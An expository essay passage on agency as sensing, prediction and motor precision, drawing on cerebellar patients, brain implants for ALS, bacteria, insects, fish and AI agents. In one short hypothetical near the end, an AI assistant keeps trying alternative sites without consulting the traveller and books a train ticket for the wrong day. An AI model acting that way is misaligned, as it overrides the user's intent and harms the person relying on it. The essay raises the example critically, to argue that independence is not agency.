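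To compensate for the delay, the researchers then adjusted the cursor's position on the screen according to how sharply the hand was speeding up or slowing down. Twelve patients overshot and undershot less with this adjustment, which in effect did some of their predicting for them.

If predictions themselves drive the muscles, as Friston proposes, losing prediction should impair even slow, simple movements. *The mystery of the cerebellum* reports that ataxia depends on the speed of movement, and that overshooting occurs mainly in fast movements. This fits better with the ordinary view that the brain uses prediction to time and correct movements that something else commands. The evidence isn't decisive, because the predictions that drive the muscles might come from other parts of the brain and survive cerebellar damage.

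People with cerebellar damage lose the ability to predict where an arm will be a fraction of a second later, but they don't lose prediction in general. Zimmet and colleagues excluded anyone with dementia, so the people they tested could presumably still foresee that they would need a train ticket in June. The loss can also affect sensing, because these patients don't seem to get the usual benefit of combining signals from a moving arm with a prediction.

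### Speaking and typing through an implant

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, gradually paralyses people but usually leaves them able to see, hear and feel. Advanced ALS and some strokes can cause locked-in syndrome, in which people are conscious and can think but have lost nearly all voluntary movement. Some can still signal by moving their eyes or eyelids, but people who are completely locked in have no reliable movement left.

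A brain–computer interface can give some of these people another way to act. It records activity in brain areas that normally control movement, and a computer decodes what the person is trying to do. The most extensive results so far come from T15, a man with ALS described in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). When he joined the trial at 45, he could still move his eyes and, slightly, his neck. Only expert interpreters could understand his speech, at about 7 words per minute, and typing with a head-tracking device was no faster.

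Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of T15's brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, the computer estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then finds the most likely words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, communicating at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right.

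His own conversation was harder to decode. The decoder got 53% of about 183,000 sentences exactly right at once. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If word errors were independent, 99% word accuracy would make about 90% of such sentences perfect, while 53% perfect sentences would correspond to a word accuracy of roughly 94%.

The language model is another example of prediction making up for imprecise output. The decoder doesn't have to identify every sound correctly, because most strings of sounds don't make a likely sentence. But its mistakes can be fluent. For example, T15 rated the output "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. A listener can't always tell which words T15 meant, so T15 has to check the screen as part of speaking.

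T15 also controlled a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of 196 squares, each about two centimetres wide, he selected targets at 2.9 bits per second, compared with 0.8 using an eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he did better with the eye tracker, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for imagined movement. The precision the task required determined which method gave him more control. Fitts's students reached about 10 bits per second with a stylus, but their rate was calculated differently.

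Other people have typed by trying to move their fingers. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report that one of two participants reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. According to Nature Asia, that is 81% of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone, and the other participant reached 47 characters per minute. The faster typist, a man with a spinal cord injury who typed without moving his fingers, had started at 30 to 40 characters per minute. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* attributes his progress to practice, because the design of the decoder stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed.

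Text on a screen lacks the timing and tone of a voice. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system at the University of California, Davis, that turns brain signals directly into sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds, whereas T15's text system typically needed nearly two seconds to finalise a sentence. The shorter delay lets speakers hear themselves almost as they speak, so the implant restores some feedback as well as movement. A reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words from a 46-year-old man with ALS to 94%, though the system has yet to be tested at that level in real time. A 58-year-old woman, a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS, sang a scale.

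Most of these systems need wires through the skin and bulky computers. Paradromics (2026), an implant company, announced in September that a woman with motor neurone disease had used its fully implanted wireless device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company did not report the device's speed or error rate.

The best results come from people who can still move their faces a little, and they don't carry over easily to those who can't. *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes a locked-in person with ALS who had long been unable to speak and depended on a ventilator. The researchers decoded sounds and words much better than chance, but warned that decoding based only on speech sounds might be too inaccurate for such a person to rely on. Slower communication may still be possible. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) report in *Spelling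 interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that their patient could spell after training with sounds that reflected the patient's brain activity.

Implants also let researchers record part of the motor command, which they can't do when they study a healthy arm. When someone copies a sentence from a screen, researchers know the intended output too, so the word error rate is a fairly direct measure of the combined motor precision of the person and the decoder.

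### Whether locked-in people have less agency

Dung holds that people with locked-in syndrome have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, which requires acting on the world without help. They score highly on his other four dimensions of agency, which include planning and acting for reasons. He doesn't say that people whose legs are paralysed have diminished agency, because they have many other ways to affect their surroundings.

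Some people will find it demeaning to say that someone who has lost sensation, prediction or movement has less agency. It sounds like saying that they are less of a person, or that others may decide things for them. People who can't speak already risk having doctors talk over them, and ranking them lower in agency could make that seem reasonable.

How much someone can affect the world is separate from how much they matter morally and from their ability to decide. A surgeon who breaks both wrists can do much less than before, but people owe her just as much respect. A woman with locked-in syndrome who wants the window open has made up her mind as fully as someone who gets up and opens it. If anything, other people have a stronger reason to find out what she wants, because she can't act on her decision without them.

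This answer works only if moral standing doesn't depend on efficacy. Dung leaves open whether agency contributes to the moral status of non-human beings, and anyone who thinks it does would have to explain which dimensions of agency count. Planning and acting for reasons seem much better candidates than the ability to lift things.

Dung's claim that locked-in people lack efficacy also seems too strong, because they can get things done by asking. He describes them as able to communicate with their eyes, and someone who can spell out "please open the window" can usually get it opened. Dung doesn't count this because another person opens the window, but a head of government who can walk also gets most things done by asking. Unlike the locked-in person, the head of government has alternatives if the staff refuse. On Shepherd's measure of control, a locked-in person succeeds often when an attentive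 helper is present and almost never otherwise, which is more informative than saying that they lack efficacy.

T15's case further suggests that efficacy is not a fixed property of a person. His carers spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment, after which he can use it for up to 19 hours without help. His efficacy is low until they connect it, then high for most of the day.

### What can replace a lost capacity

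IW replaced proprioception with vision, a sense he already had. People with cerebellar damage can also fall back on feedback, but it arrives late, so they have to move slowly or keep correcting. Nothing else in the body can replace the muscles, so someone who has lost nearly all movement needs a machine or another person, however well they see and predict. The bottling machine was limited in the same way, since looking repeatedly could make up for much of its prediction error but not for the noise in its motor.

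Prediction may matter more to recovery than it seems, because relearning depends on it. IW and the typist with the spinal cord injury both improved a great deal with practice. People with cerebellar ataxia, however, have trouble adapting to new demands, and according to *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, training often helps them little, so they rely on devices or other people to reach, balance and walk. Someone who loses the ability to update predictions may therefore lose both accuracy and the usual means of regaining it.

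The comparison isn't fair, though. IW fell ill at 19, his condition has been stable since, and he had practised for more than 40 years by the time Miall and colleagues tested him. The patients in Zimmet's experiments were between 44 and 78, and many had diseases that get worse with time. Their apparent inability to relearn could be partly due to age, or to the disease changing what they had to relearn as it advanced.

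The amount of attention required also differs. Decades later, IW was still planning and supervising movements that other people make without noticing. Speaking through an implant takes effort too, though the user may find ways to reduce it. T15 found mouthing words silently less tiring than voicing them, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. In tests, 96.5% of his words were decoded correctly when he mouthed them, compared with more than 99% when he voiced them. Imagining speech could be even easier, but it is much harder to decode. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that between 26% and 54% of words were decoded incorrectly with a large vocabulary.

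None of these losses seems to limit how far ahead a person can plan, the way poor memory or poor judgement might. T15 kept a full-time job, and GL ran a family. But an ordinary day requires more planning. IW has to plan how to sit down, and T15 has to make sure that someone can connect his equipment in the morning. A person in either position can still decide in March to go to a wedding in June, but has to think through many more steps to get there.

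## Comparisons between species

People who lose a sense or the use of their limbs can still rely on a human brain and years of experience. Species differ far more widely, from a bacterium with no nervous system to a hawk that can spot prey a kilometre away. If agency depends on sensing, prediction and control of movement, species that are better at all three should generally control more of their surroundings and plan further ahead.

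### A bacterium that can't steer

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight "runs" that last about a second. Between runs it "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a more or less random new direction. It can't turn towards food, but its receptors detect attractive chemicals in the water, and if the concentration is rising as it swims, it tends to wait longer before the next tumble. Its runs towards the source therefore last longer on average than its runs away, and it gradually drifts up the gradient.

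Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, with equal numbers of runs in each direction. If runs up the gradient last 1.1 seconds and runs down it last 0.9 seconds, the cell swims 22 micrometres up and 18 down every two seconds. Its net gain is 4 micrometres, a tenth of the distance it swims.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cells use to climb chemical gradients. They exposed immobilised cells to small changes in concentration and recorded the response of a signalling enzyme, then tracked other cells as they swam freely in gradients. In shallow gradients, a cell takes in only about 0.01 bits per second. It would need about 100 times as much to know before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. But Mattingly and colleagues proved that, for a cell that moves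 as *E. coli* does, 0.01 bits per second is enough to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed their information allowed.

Such a small amount of information is useful because the cell needs only a slight advantage. Someone who guesses coin tosses correctly 55% of the time has 0.007 bits of information about each toss, but on average wins ten more bets than they lose in every hundred. The information needed grows with the square of the advantage, so being right 51% of the time takes about a twenty-fifth as much. For the same reason, a cell with four times as much information can climb at most twice as fast.

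Balancing a stick is impossible below a certain number of bits per step, but climbing a gradient has no such threshold. A cell that swims the wrong way for a few seconds moves only a short distance down the gradient. Where the concentration rose by about half every millimetre, the cells drifted up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second. After a minute, their average climb would be 0.1 millimetres, but their random swimming would typically scatter them by 0.15 millimetres, so about a quarter would be at a lower concentration than where they started. After an hour at the same steepness, the average climb would be about 6 millimetres and the scatter about 1 millimetre, so almost every cell would have climbed.

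In a later paper, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) asked why the cells get so little information. Molecules reach a cell's surface at random, which limits how accurately any sensor could measure their concentration. Berg and Purcell had argued that bacteria come close to this limit. But Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* gets at most about 1.4% of the available information in very shallow gradients, and about 10% in the steepest ones they considered, because noise in the cell's signalling destroys the rest.

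A perfect sensor would help less than you would expect from these percentages. According to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), an ideal cell drifts only a few times faster than a real one. This roughly matches the prediction for steeper gradients, where ten times as much information should allow about three times the speed. The motors that drive the cell aren't the main limit on its speed either. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) compared the information on the sensory side with what reaches the motors, and found that the motor side loses little in shallow gradients. But the pattern of movement matters. By the formula in the 2021 paper, a cell with a different pattern of runs and tumbles might climb up to 1.9 times as fast on the same information.

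Whether or not a bacterium counts as an agent, it has a little control over where it ends up. It doesn't plan, but relies on the fact that if swimming in one direction has improved its conditions over the last second, it will probably continue to do so over the next.

### Catching prey in flight

A dragonfly takes about half a second to catch a flying insect. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, species that hunt from a perch succeed 83 to 97% of the time. To study how dragonflies do this, Mischiati, Lin and colleagues (2015) stuck reflective markers on them and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a system of pulleys, according to HHMI, the American medical institute that ran their laboratory.

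The dragonflies turned their bodies to line up with the prey's path and approach from below, even when the prey kept to the same course. Mischiati, Lin and colleagues point out in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights* that a turn by either animal can move the prey's image across the dragonfly's eye, so the image's movement alone doesn't show that the prey has changed course. But the dragonflies rotated their heads to compensate for their own turns, which kept the image almost still.

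The dragonfly's head compensated for the body's turns within about 4 milliseconds, whereas a dragonfly takes about 50 to react when its prey swerves. If the body turned at 500 degrees per second, the image would slip by 25 degrees in 50 milliseconds but by only 2 degrees in 4. The researchers concluded that the dragonfly predicts the effects of its own turns, as well as the movement of its prey. The timing rules out a response to what the eyes see, but it is weaker evidence against a fast reflex driven by sensors elsewhere in the body. If the researchers are right, prediction also makes the dragonfly's vision more useful, because once the head has cancelled the expected movement of the image, any remaining movement shows that the prey has done something unexpected.

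Other insects seem to manage with much less prediction. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, filmed a 6-millimetre robber fly and a 4-millimetre killer fly as they attacked beads and other targets. A simple feedback rule, proportional navigation, reproduced their flight paths. Sailors know that if another ship gets closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide, and the rule relies on this fact. A fly that follows it turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction of its prey changes. The robber fly turns about three times as fast as that direction changes, and the killer fly about one and a half times as fast.

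The flies can rely on feedback partly because they respond quickly. The robber fly responds to what it sees after about 28 milliseconds, and the killer fly after about 18. Both fly at about 0.7 metres per second, so in that time the robber fly travels only 20 millimetres and the killer fly 12. The robber fly attacks from 8 to 79 centimetres away, which usually leaves plenty of time for corrections. A larger animal using the same rule might respond too late, because it has longer nerves and a heavier body to turn.

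Flight paths alone can't show which animals predict. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a dragonfly's path fits proportional navigation about as well as it fits several other rules, which is why the timing of the head movements matters. Similarly, the flies might make predictions that their paths don't reveal. In fish, however, the simple rule doesn't even describe the path. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* tested a version that also extrapolated the prey's changing direction to make up for the fish's delay. This version turned too little in some chases and too much in others, and caught less prey than the fish did.

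These hunters differ in how much they predict, but none needs to predict beyond the end of a short chase. A dragonfly may predict its own movements extremely well without planning hours ahead.

### Sensing range and stopping distance

To plan a response to something, an animal has to detect it before it is too late to choose. Snyder, Nelson and colleagues (2007), in *Omnidirectional Sensory and Motor Volumes in Electric Fish*, therefore compared how far an animal senses with how far it travels before it can stop. They distinguished three cases:

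- Collision mode: the animal can't sense as far as its stopping distance, so it will run into things.
- Reactive mode: the two distances are about equal, so the animal has to respond immediately.
- Deliberative mode: the animal senses much further than it needs to stop, so it has time to choose between responses.

They studied the black ghost knifefish, which hunts in the dark. It produces a weak electric field, and about 14,000 receptors in its skin detect how nearby objects distort the field. A simulation based on measurements of the fish showed that it could detect a water flea about 34 millimetres from its body in any direction. This was only slightly more than it needed to stop, so the fish was in reactive mode. The paper's estimates for other animals vary enormously:

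| Animal | Distance at which it detects prey | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Black ghost knifefish | about 3 cm | about the same |
| Bat | at least 1 to 2 m | 1.3 to 1.8 m |
| Dolphin | about 100 m | much shorter |
| Bird of prey | over 1 km | much shorter |

The knifefish also changes its speed when its sensing range changes. In water that conducts electricity better, it began responding to prey at 12 millimetres instead of 28, and its searching speed fell from 99 to 71 millimetres per second. Slowing down gave it 0.17 seconds to cover those 12 millimetres, instead of the 0.12 seconds it would have had at its original speed.

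Unlike an animal that sees by sunlight, the fish has to produce the signal it senses with, and a longer range would take too much energy. The signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the range takes 16 times the energy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a 15-gram fish uses 300 joules a day, about 3 of them on its electric field. With double the range, the field would use 48 joules a day. Doubling the range again would raise that to 768, more than twice what the fish now uses for everything.

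The ratio of sensing range to stopping distance shows how much time an animal has to plan, but not whether it uses that time. A tortoise can stop almost instantly and see well beyond its own length, so the ratio puts it in deliberative mode even if it never thinks about where to go next. The ratio also combines sensing with movement, since it rises when an animal either senses farther or stops in a shorter distance.

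### Eyes above the water

Malcolm MacIver, who worked on the knifefish study, noticed that a fish that hunts water fleas by sight searches about the same volume of water as the knifefish, roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres. This surprised him, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017), because he had expected sight to reach much further than an electric field. Sight is limited in water because water absorbs and scatters light. Light travels between 10 centimetres and 2 metres in shallow fresh water before this happens, while in air it can travel at least 25 kilometres.

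MacIver, the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz and their colleagues then looked for signs of this difference in 59 fossil species from the period when vertebrates moved onto land. *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017) reports that eyes tripled in size and shifted to the top of the head long before fins became limbs. Earth Magazine's *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land* gives the average eye socket width as 13 millimetres at first and 36 millimetres about 12 million years later.

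A model of vision suggests that larger eyes helped mainly in air, where they would have extended an animal's range of sight from 200 metres to 600. In water, they would have extended it only from just over 6 metres to nearly 7. MacIver and colleagues think that the animals hunted like crocodiles, watching the shore from just below the surface with their eyes above it, and that seeing prey on land gave an advantage to those that could crawl out after it. The eye sockets of a group that later returned to the water shrank to 14 millimetres, according to Quanta Magazine. This is good evidence that eye size depended on seeing through air.

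On these figures, moving from water to air with larger eyes increased visual range about 100-fold. The volume an animal could survey would have grown up to a million-fold (100³), as *Neuroscience needs evolution* states. MacIver argues that seeing so far ahead favoured animals that could compare possible futures. Eye sockets show roughly how well an animal could see but not how it used the information, so they can't confirm this. The neuroscientist Barbara Finlay told Quanta Magazine that she doubts planning arose only with vision, citing salmon, which use smell to find their way upstream.

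### When planning beats habit

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested the idea with simulated animals. A prey animal had to cross a grid to a safe cell at least 14 moves away while a predator hunted it. Some prey acted from habit, replaying a whole sequence of moves that had led to survival before. Others planned by simulating, before every move, what they and the predator might do next, considering up to 5,000 future states. With four directions, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to make six moves and 16,384 ways to make seven, so even the best planners could plan only about six moves ahead.

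In an open space, prey that could see further survived more often and benefited more from extra planning. But at every visual range, habit worked about as well as the most extensive planning, because the same sort of route, along the edge, usually worked best.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles, measuring clutter on a scale where 0 meant none. Planning and habit did about equally well when clutter was low (0 to 0.3) or high (0.7 to 0.9). Planning did significantly better only at moderate levels (0.4 to 0.6). When there were many obstacles, the prey had few routes to choose from. With a moderate number, the best route depended on where the predator was, and planners hid behind obstacles or lured the predator the wrong way.

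The benefit of planning also depended on how far prey could see. When Mugan and MacIver let planners in moderately cluttered spaces see only one, three or five cells ahead, they survived no more often than prey that acted from habit but could see further. The short-sighted planners often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing areas with many connecting routes, and otherwise acted from habit, survived about as often as prey that planned before every move.

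Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning is useful in savanna-like country, with its patches of cover and open ground, but not in open water, which is too empty, or on coral reefs, which are too dense. They compared their simulated grids with real habitats using lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are distributed. Reefs and other dense underwater habitats averaged between 0.12 and 0.49, land habitats between 0.23 and 1.35, and sparse coastal waters above 1.16. These ranges overlap, so if the simulation is right, planning should be useful in some underwater habitats and of little use in some land habitats.

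The comparison also made habit unusually weak. Habit-driven animals used open-loop control: once they had chosen a sequence of moves, they completed it even if the predator was waiting in their path. A real animal that couldn't plan could still run behind the nearest bush whenever it saw a predator, and the simulation doesn't show how much better planning would be than good reflexes of this kind. The planners also had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Less accurate predictions would presumably have reduced their advantage.

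### Moving in order to sense

These comparisons treat an animal's sensing range as if it were fixed, but animals can often improve what they sense by moving. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, distinguish three ways in which an agent can control what it senses:

- Mechanistic control physically changes the signals that reach the sensors. A rat does this when it sniffs, and a bat does it when it calls and listens for the echo.
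- Strategic control adjusts sensing in response to what the agent has already sensed or expects, as when a bat changes its calls while closing in on a moth.
- Agentic control is the choice of how to sense, including whether to move at all.

*E. coli* has to swim to learn about a gradient. In still water with a fixed gradient, the concentration around the cell changes only because the cell swims, so if it stopped, it would have no different concentrations to compare. If it swam twice as fast, the concentration would change twice as quickly, and in a shallow gradient the cell would get about four times as much information per second, other things being equal.

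Movement helps people perceive some things too. Tummala and Hartmann cite evidence that people judge distance more accurately when their own movements shift the image on the retina than when they keep still and experimenters replay the same shifts. The image is the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from something else, such as signals about the movement itself. But moving makes little difference to how well people judge roughness by touch, and it can make them worse at recognising flat patterns. Bats hunting silent, motionless prey move as little as possible but keep calling.

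Choosing a movement can matter more than carrying it out. In one experiment, people identified shapes by touch. They did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter chose. But people following a maze by touch did worse when they chose their own route. Choosing takes effort and helps only if the person chooses well.

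Active sensing makes it harder to score species on each capacity separately, because moving more precisely may let an animal sense more. Animals that researchers restrain may also sense less than they would in the wild. Restrained bats, for example, make weaker and less focused calls than bats in free flight.

### Other explanations for planning

Even if animals that see far tend to plan further ahead, something else might explain both. Long sight may not be enough for planning. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence that reptiles plan than that they have mental maps. They suggest that planning also requires a large or fast brain. If an animal has four choices at each step, every extra step quadruples the number of sequences to consider, whereas the computation needed to follow a habit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.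 Mammals and birds are warm-blooded, which speeds up their neurons and may have made planning feasible.

Body size and diet could also affect how much agency an animal has. *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective* describes how the ancestors of monkeys and apes grew from a few hundred grams to several kilograms. Larger animals needed more food, so they foraged over larger areas, where planning a route was presumably more useful. But these animals had also inherited sharp daytime vision, so we can't tell from their history alone how much each change contributed.

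Social life may also have driven the evolution of planning, because an animal that lives in a group has to anticipate what the others will do. Mugan and MacIver suggest instead that brain circuits could have evolved first for planning routes and later been used for social decisions and making tools. Planning may also have begun in trees. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* proposes that early mammals, which were probably small, nocturnal and tree-dwelling, benefited from imagining different paths along the branches before choosing one.

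Comparing more species doesn't necessarily help to separate these explanations. Twenty species of hawk may all have sharp eyes because they inherited them from one ancestor, so comparing them with twenty species of fish gives closer to two independent observations than forty. The move onto land doesn't necessarily help either, because it changed sensing and movement together. It altered what vertebrates could see and required jointed limbs, along with new brain circuits to control them.

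Which species has more control also depends on the task. A dragonfly catches most of the insects it chases, and a person with a net would probably catch far fewer, but the person has more control in other tasks, such as draining a pond.

Better evidence could come from lineages in which one capacity changed and most others didn't, or in which the same change happened several times. Schmitz planned to look in the fossil record for other moves between water and land, such as that of marine reptiles. A comparison between dolphins and fish that hunt the same prey by sight would be harder to interpret. Sonar gives dolphins a long sensing range in water, so they should plan further ahead than the fish if range is what matters. But dolphins are also large, warm-blooded, big-brained and social, so even if they do, their sonar may not be the reason.

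## Cases that the three capacities do not settle

The claim that agency depends on sensing, prediction and precision is easier to apply to bacteria, dragonflies and dolphins, which all have goals, move their own bodies, and have a clear boundary at their skin or cell wall. It is harder to apply to things that lack one of those features, and to an animal in a cage, which has all of them but can do very little.

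### A lathe that hardly ever misses

A computer-guided lathe shapes a spinning metal bar with a cutting tool. Sensors measure the tool's position, the controller predicts how much the metal will expand as it warms and adjusts for it, and the finished part may be within a hundredth of a millimetre of the drawing. A machinist working by hand would struggle to match that. If agency depended only on sensing, prediction and control of movement, the lathe would seem to have more agency than the person operating it.

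The lathe has a goal in the broad sense that covers thermostats. When the tool meets a hard patch in the metal, the controller pushes harder to keep it on the programmed path. So the lathe would still qualify if the three capacities determined how much agency a system has only when the system has goals. But the lathe has no goal of its own. It will turn a candlestick or a table leg, depending on which program someone loads.

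Requiring a system to set its own goals would exclude too many systems. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. The taxi still has to choose a route and avoid a cyclist who swerves in front of it. Miehling and colleagues set three conditions for functional agency. One is acting towards a given objective, and none of them requires the system to choose that objective.

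A better reply is that the lathe's capacities are narrower than they look. It locates its tool to a hundredth of a millimetre, but a basic model may not detect that nobody has loaded a bar. It would then run for ten minutes without cutting anything, much as the dung beetle makes the movements of plugging its nest when it has nothing to plug it with. The machinist would notice the missing bar, the smell of burning oil and the mistake in the drawing. The machinist senses and predicts far more of what affects whether the right part gets made than the lathe does.

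This reply works only while the lathe is simple. An engineer could add cameras, microphones and a program that checks drawings. The lathe would then get better at making parts, but it would not obviously become more of an agent than the machinist, so something besides the three capacities seems to matter.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, and they separate having goals and working without outside control from representing the world and forming expectations. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering about, checks the dust from time to time and switches itself on and off. Suppose another version waits for its owner to press a button. The two versions have the same sensors, map and wheels, but if the owner goes away for two weeks, only the first keeps the floor clean.

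Both vacuum cleaners have a goal in the broad sense and are equal in all three capacities, but one controls the state of the floor in more circumstances. So even among goal-directed systems, the three capacities can't determine how much agency a system has unless we also hold fixed how independently it works.

### Agents that hardly move

A general with a bad tremor can direct an army from a desk, while a sniper with steady hands controls only what happens within range of one rifle. The claim can cover both if we replace bodily movement with any output whose effects the agent can sense. The general's outputs are orders. The general compares reports from the front with what the orders should have achieved, then issues new orders. Precision now means how closely the troops' actions match the orders. If an order passes through five officers who each relay it correctly nine times in ten, it arrives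 intact only 59% of the time.

An agent doesn't have to observe the effects of every action. People who write wills never find out what came of them, but writing a will is plainly an action. The writer needs only to know, from their own or other people's experience, what wills do.

Software agents have no limbs, so they depend on this wider notion of output. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model writes text and the ordinary software around it, called the runtime, runs some of that text as commands. The runtime then adds the results to what the model reads next. An agent repairing a program can therefore edit a line, run the tests, read the error message and edit the line again.

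METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI agents can do by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months.

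Frequent checking may be one reason agents can complete long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any of them fails. To complete it half the time without checking, an agent would have to get each step right 99.3% of the time. If the agent noticed every failure and could try that step once more, 91.7% would be enough. An agent can therefore have a long time horizon without a long planning horizon, because it can check often instead of predicting far ahead.

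Precision of control hardly limits software agents, because a computer normally runs a command exactly as written. Two agents with the same tools can differ in what they read and what they expect, but not in how steadily they act. For software, the claim that agency depends on three capacities is therefore mostly a claim about sensing and prediction.

Even those two may not explain every failure. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If we called these failures of prediction because the models didn't foresee what a good judge would think, almost any lack of judgement would count as poor prediction, and the claim would be very hard to disprove.

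### Whether an agent needs a body

One might object that orders and commands are poor substitutes for movement because agency requires a body. Miller (2025) defends a version of this view in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic. Miller also states the three-part claim almost exactly, with bodily movements as what the agent predicts and carries out.

To be embodied in Miller's sense, a thinking thing must be able to sense the physical world and directly control something in it. What it controls needn't be attached to it, so someone who could move objects by telekinesis would qualify. The general qualifies too, because giving an order, or even consenting to one, takes some bodily movement. This keeps the body in the account but makes it almost irrelevant, since more precise control of their lips would do little to help the general win.

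Miller's main argument is that an agent must be able to compare what it expected with what happened. In a purely imagined action, the expectation and the result are the same, so the agent can never be wrong. An agent therefore needs a world outside itself. That world needn't be physical, so a brain in a vat could be an agent in a simulated world, provided that something other than the brain generated the simulation. Miller concludes that agency requires a "sense of embodiment", but not an actual body.

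The step about imagination is doubtful, because dreams can surprise the dreamer. Someone who dreams of throwing a ball may watch it turn into a bird. But even if the argument works, it shows that an agent needs feedback from outside, not that it needs a sense of having a body. Miller counts AlphaGo as a limited agent because it tries to win and anticipates how the board will change, and a Go program presumably has no sense of having a body. If having that sense means only acting on something outside oneself and receiving the effects, then the general and the software agent have it too.

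Miller argues that language models such as GPT-4 are not agents, because they produce likely text without aiming at anything. Even if this is true of a model by itself, the argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps editing a program until the tests pass.

A body affects what an agent can control more than it affects whether something is an agent. AlphaGo can act only on a Go board, and a software agent can rewrite a program but can't unblock a drain unless it can direct a robot or a person to do it.

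### Ability without independence

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would object to treating METR's results as a measure of agency. They argue that benchmarks based on completing tasks, including METR's earlier work on long tasks, confuse agency with intelligence. They propose three other dimensions for agents built on language models:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from task to task.
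- Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions, without repeatedly asking a person what to do.
- Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when something gets in the way, changing its strategy if the first one fails.

None of these is sensing, prediction or precision. Boddy and Joseph suggest measuring them from a model's internal activity and adjusting them with "agency sliders", so that a very capable system could have little agency. The sliders are only a proposal so far.

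If agency is the capacity to bring about outcomes in line with one's goals, independence and persistence add to it only when they make those outcomes more likely. Suppose two assistants are each booking a train to a wedding, and the railway's website is down. One asks the traveller what to do. The other tries a second site, then a third, and books a ticket for the wrong day. The second is more independent and more persistent, but the first is more likely to get the traveller to the wedding. Preference rigidity may even reduce agency, since an agent that insists on the same method for every task will do some tasks badly.

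Persistence is also less separate from ability than Boddy and Joseph suggest. An agent that changes its strategy after a failure has to notice the failure and have some idea what might work instead, which takes sensing and prediction. But they are right that a list of completed tasks doesn't show how much an agent would do without supervision. The two vacuum cleaners might score the same on a test in which someone always pressed the button.

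### Where the agent ends

A blind man can detect a kerb a metre ahead with a cane but not without it. Whether that metre counts as part of his sensing range depends on whether the cane is part of him or part of his surroundings. Abel and colleagues cite a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or not, depending on how they are using it.

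An adviser raises the same problem. Suppose Ann has to choose the correct turning at each of three junctions to reach her destination. On her own she chooses correctly 60% of the time, so she arrives on 22% of her trips. When Ben gives her directions, she chooses correctly 95% of the time and arrives on 86%. Clara, who always drives alone, chooses correctly 80% of the time and arrives on 51%. Ann has more control than Clara over where she ends up if Ben is part of the agent, and less if we judge her by what she can do alone.

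We could also leave Ben in the car but count him as part of Ann's surroundings. Ann would still arrive on 86% of her trips. If Ben is part of the agent, his knowledge of the roads helps the agent predict where each turning leads, but if he is part of the surroundings, Ann gets the same information by listening to him, which counts as sensing. Similarly, a driver who has memorised a map uses it to predict, while reading the map at the junction counts as sensing. For a given set of people and things in the car, where we draw the agent's boundary changes how much each capacity contributes but not the success rate.

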